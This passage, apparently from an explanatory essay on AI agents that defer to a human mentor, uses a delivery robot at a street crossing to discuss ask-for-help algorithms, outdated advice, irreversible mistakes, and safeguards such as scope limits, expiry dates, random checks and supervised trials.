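1. It starts with a finite list of rules that approximates the whole class, and gives every rule the same weight.
2. At most steps it picks a rule at random, with heavier rules more likely, and looks up the action that the rule recommends.
3. At randomly chosen steps it asks the mentor, and reduces the weight of rules that gave a different answer.
4. Before acting, it looks for the nearest stored case in which the mentor took the recommended action. If that case is too far away, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
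5. Otherwise, it takes the recommended action.

Suppose the chosen rule recommends crossing with a car at 60 meters, and the nearest stored "cross" is from 80 meters. The gap is 20 meters, so if the distance limit is 10 meters, the robot asks the operator. A stored "wait" from 61 meters makes no difference, because it doesn't support crossing. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance limit limits the harm from any that occur.

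The distance limit has to shrink as the planned number of steps, T, grows. If a single number describes each situation, the limit is proportional to T<sup>−2/3</sup>, which is 0.01 for a thousand steps and 0.0001 for a million.

With this algorithm, the agent's total added risk and its rate of questions both approach zero as T grows, though the total number of questions can keep rising. If n numbers describe each situation, the main term in the limit on questions is T<sup>(4n+1)/(4n+2)</sup>. The table shows this term without the formula's other factors, so it indicates how the number of questions grows, not how many a real robot would ask.

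| Steps | Questions if n = 1 | Questions if n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 316 (32%) | 848 (85%) |
| 1 million | 100,000 (10%) | 720,000 (72%) |
| 1 billion | 32 million (3.2%) | 611 million (61%) |

In the n = 1 column, the share of steps on which the system asks a question falls by a factor of 10, while the number of questions rises by a factor of 100,000. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a system can need less help per task, but not that it will eventually stop needing help. When ten numbers describe each situation, even the share falls very slowly, and a robot at a real crossing may need more than ten to describe the traffic, the weather and the road.

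The added risk is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, so an agent can have a low added risk and still be dangerous. If an operator's decisions carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per crossing, the operator has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 crossings safely, and a robot that does equally well has an added risk of zero. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. The model also assumes that the mentor follows one fixed rule, but an operator may answer the same question differently when tired.

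### Advice that has gone out of date

Suppose the operator said yes to crossing when the speed limit at the library was 30 km/h, and the city later raises it to 50. The robot needs seven seconds to cross. A car 75 meters away used to take nine seconds to arrive, but now takes 5.4. The distance still matches the stored case, but following the old advice could now get the robot hit.

In principle, outdated advice is another failure of similarity, because a complete description would include the speed of the car. Plaut and colleagues allow the risk of an action to vary over time, but they keep the mentor's rule fixed and require local generalization to hold at every step, so any change that affects the right answer has to appear in the description. It is still useful to treat outdated advice separately, because no robot measures everything that might change. An expiry date might help with a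 change that the robot can't detect, while a better measure of distance doesn't.

*SafeCommit* (2026) presents a way for software agents to check old information before they act on it. The system keeps a set of possible current states of the world that fit the evidence, and releases an action only if that action is safe in all of them. If no action passes, the system runs a probe, a check with few side effects, to rule out some of those states, and then tries again. If there is still no action that passes, it can fall back on a safer course.

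For example, an agent may remember that a database is a test copy and plan to delete some records. The deletion is safe if the database is still a test copy but not if the company has since put it into use. The agent could first check this by reading the database's settings, which changes nothing. It doesn't need to count the records, because *SafeCommit* treats two possibilities as equivalent when exactly the same actions are safe in both.

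A probe can save the operator from having to answer a question, but the method protects only against possibilities the system has kept in its set. If the set doesn't include the possibility that another program now depends on the test copy, the agent may delete the records without checking for it.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

If wrong advice makes the robot wait for a car that was never a danger, it loses a few seconds and stays in a live state, but if it crosses in front of a car, it may not be able to try again. Plaut distinguishes irreversible errors from irreparable ones because people can adequately repair some damage that they can't reverse. For example, a university can buy another copy of a lost textbook, but a lost medical sample may be impossible to replace.

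Whether an error is recoverable also depends on who is nearby. The robot arm at the microwave could recover from a dropped mug only if someone put the mug back. A system may also have difficulty telling which mistakes it can recover from. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) presents an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid irreversible states, and to request an intervention when it is in one. It needed thousands of labels marking states as reversible or irreversible, though fewer than earlier methods. Salerno and colleagues suggest a simpler aid for software agents, showing in each permission request whether the user could undo the action.

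The first model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell compares agent and mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it doesn't count the harm if an early action leads the agent into worse situations than the mentor would have faced. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to such lasting effects. It illustrates the problem with a choice between two actions. One leads to "Heaven", with a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to "Hell", with a reward of 0. Without help or prior knowledge, an agent can't tell which is which until it has made an irreversible choice.

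Plaut and colleagues' new measure compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the mentor would have gone to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent loses almost one point per step for the rest of the period. Under assumptions much like the earlier ones, they prove that the agent's average loss and how often it asks questions both approach zero. The agent never needs to return to the start, and the number of possible situations can be infinite.

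This is the closest theory has come to showing that a system can become self-sufficient where mistakes are permanent. The researchers say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a perfect measure of the distance between situations, full knowledge of the current situation, and a great deal of computation. When many numbers describe each situation, the number of questions again grows almost as fast as the number of steps. With earlier examples, the agent could ask considerably fewer questions, because it would no longer have to learn everything by asking.

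*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) offers another guarantee for an agent that returns control to a trusted mentor when it is uncertain. For any event that has a simple enough description, the agent's own policy will not cause it until a mentor has. That would stop the robot from being the first to drive into the canal, but one careless act by a mentor could remove the protection. Finding a version that a computer can run remains future work.

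If no mentor is available, the system may be able to do nothing instead. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either follow a policy it has learned or abstain. It can learn safely by trying the policy in cases close to the familiar ones, where errors can't be catastrophic. If every case is far from the familiar ones, it has no safe way to find out where the policy works. Abstaining must also be safe, which it isn't for a robot already in the middle of the road.

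### Limits, expiry dates, checks and trials

The operator at the library could replace "yes" with "You may cross here in daylight, on a dry road, if every approaching car is at least 80 meters away and traffic is no faster than 30 km/h." A *limit on scope* like this is safer than asking the robot to judge similarity. It also correctly covers a car at 120 meters, which is very different from one at 80 but less dangerous. The robot must be able to measure every condition, and it still has to ask about every crossing outside the limit, which would be 40 a month if 60 of its 100 monthly crossings fell within it.

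An *expiry date* limits how long the robot relies on advice after a change that it can't detect. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that something makes the advice wrong. The probability that the advice is still right is 93% after a week, 74% after a month and 3% after a year. Weekly renewal keeps the risk of outdated advice below 7%, but the robot has to ask 52 questions a year. If a change is foreseeable, it is better for the advice to expire when the change happens than on a set date. Advice that applies "until the speed limit changes" expires at the right time, provided that someone tells the robot about the change.

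*Renewed checks* can find errors that nobody foresaw. The robot might ask about 2% of its crossings at random, even when it has suitable advice, much as the algorithm of Plaut, Zhu and Russell does. If the advice has become wrong, and a check always reveals this, the robot will discover the error after 50 crossings on average. That delay is acceptable if each wrong crossing wastes a minute. If each carries a 1% risk of a collision, the chance of a collision before the first check is about one in three. More frequent checks reduce that risk but bring back the repetitive approval requests that operators stop reading.

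*Trials under supervision* let an operator see how the robot applies the advice before it works alone. Gated exploration can include such a stage, since the robot asks for permission one level at a time. Trials are good at revealing common mistakes, such as ignoring ice if they include icy days, but poor at ruling out rare disasters. As with the 300 trips without a call about the library gate, 300 crossings without an accident are consistent with an accident rate of about 1 in 100, which would make an accident almost certain over 1,000 crossings. Showing this way that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without an accident, and the supervisor would have to stay attentive through them despite Bainbridge's half-hour limit.

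The robot can still reuse some advice widely, depending on what would happen if the advice were wrong. It can apply "Wait when a car is closer than 80 meters" at every crossing on campus, as long as it is still on the pavement, because a mistake there would only delay the robot. "Cross when the nearest car is 80 meters away" needs narrow limits and regular renewal, and the robot should ask again whenever it can't confirm that the conditions hold.
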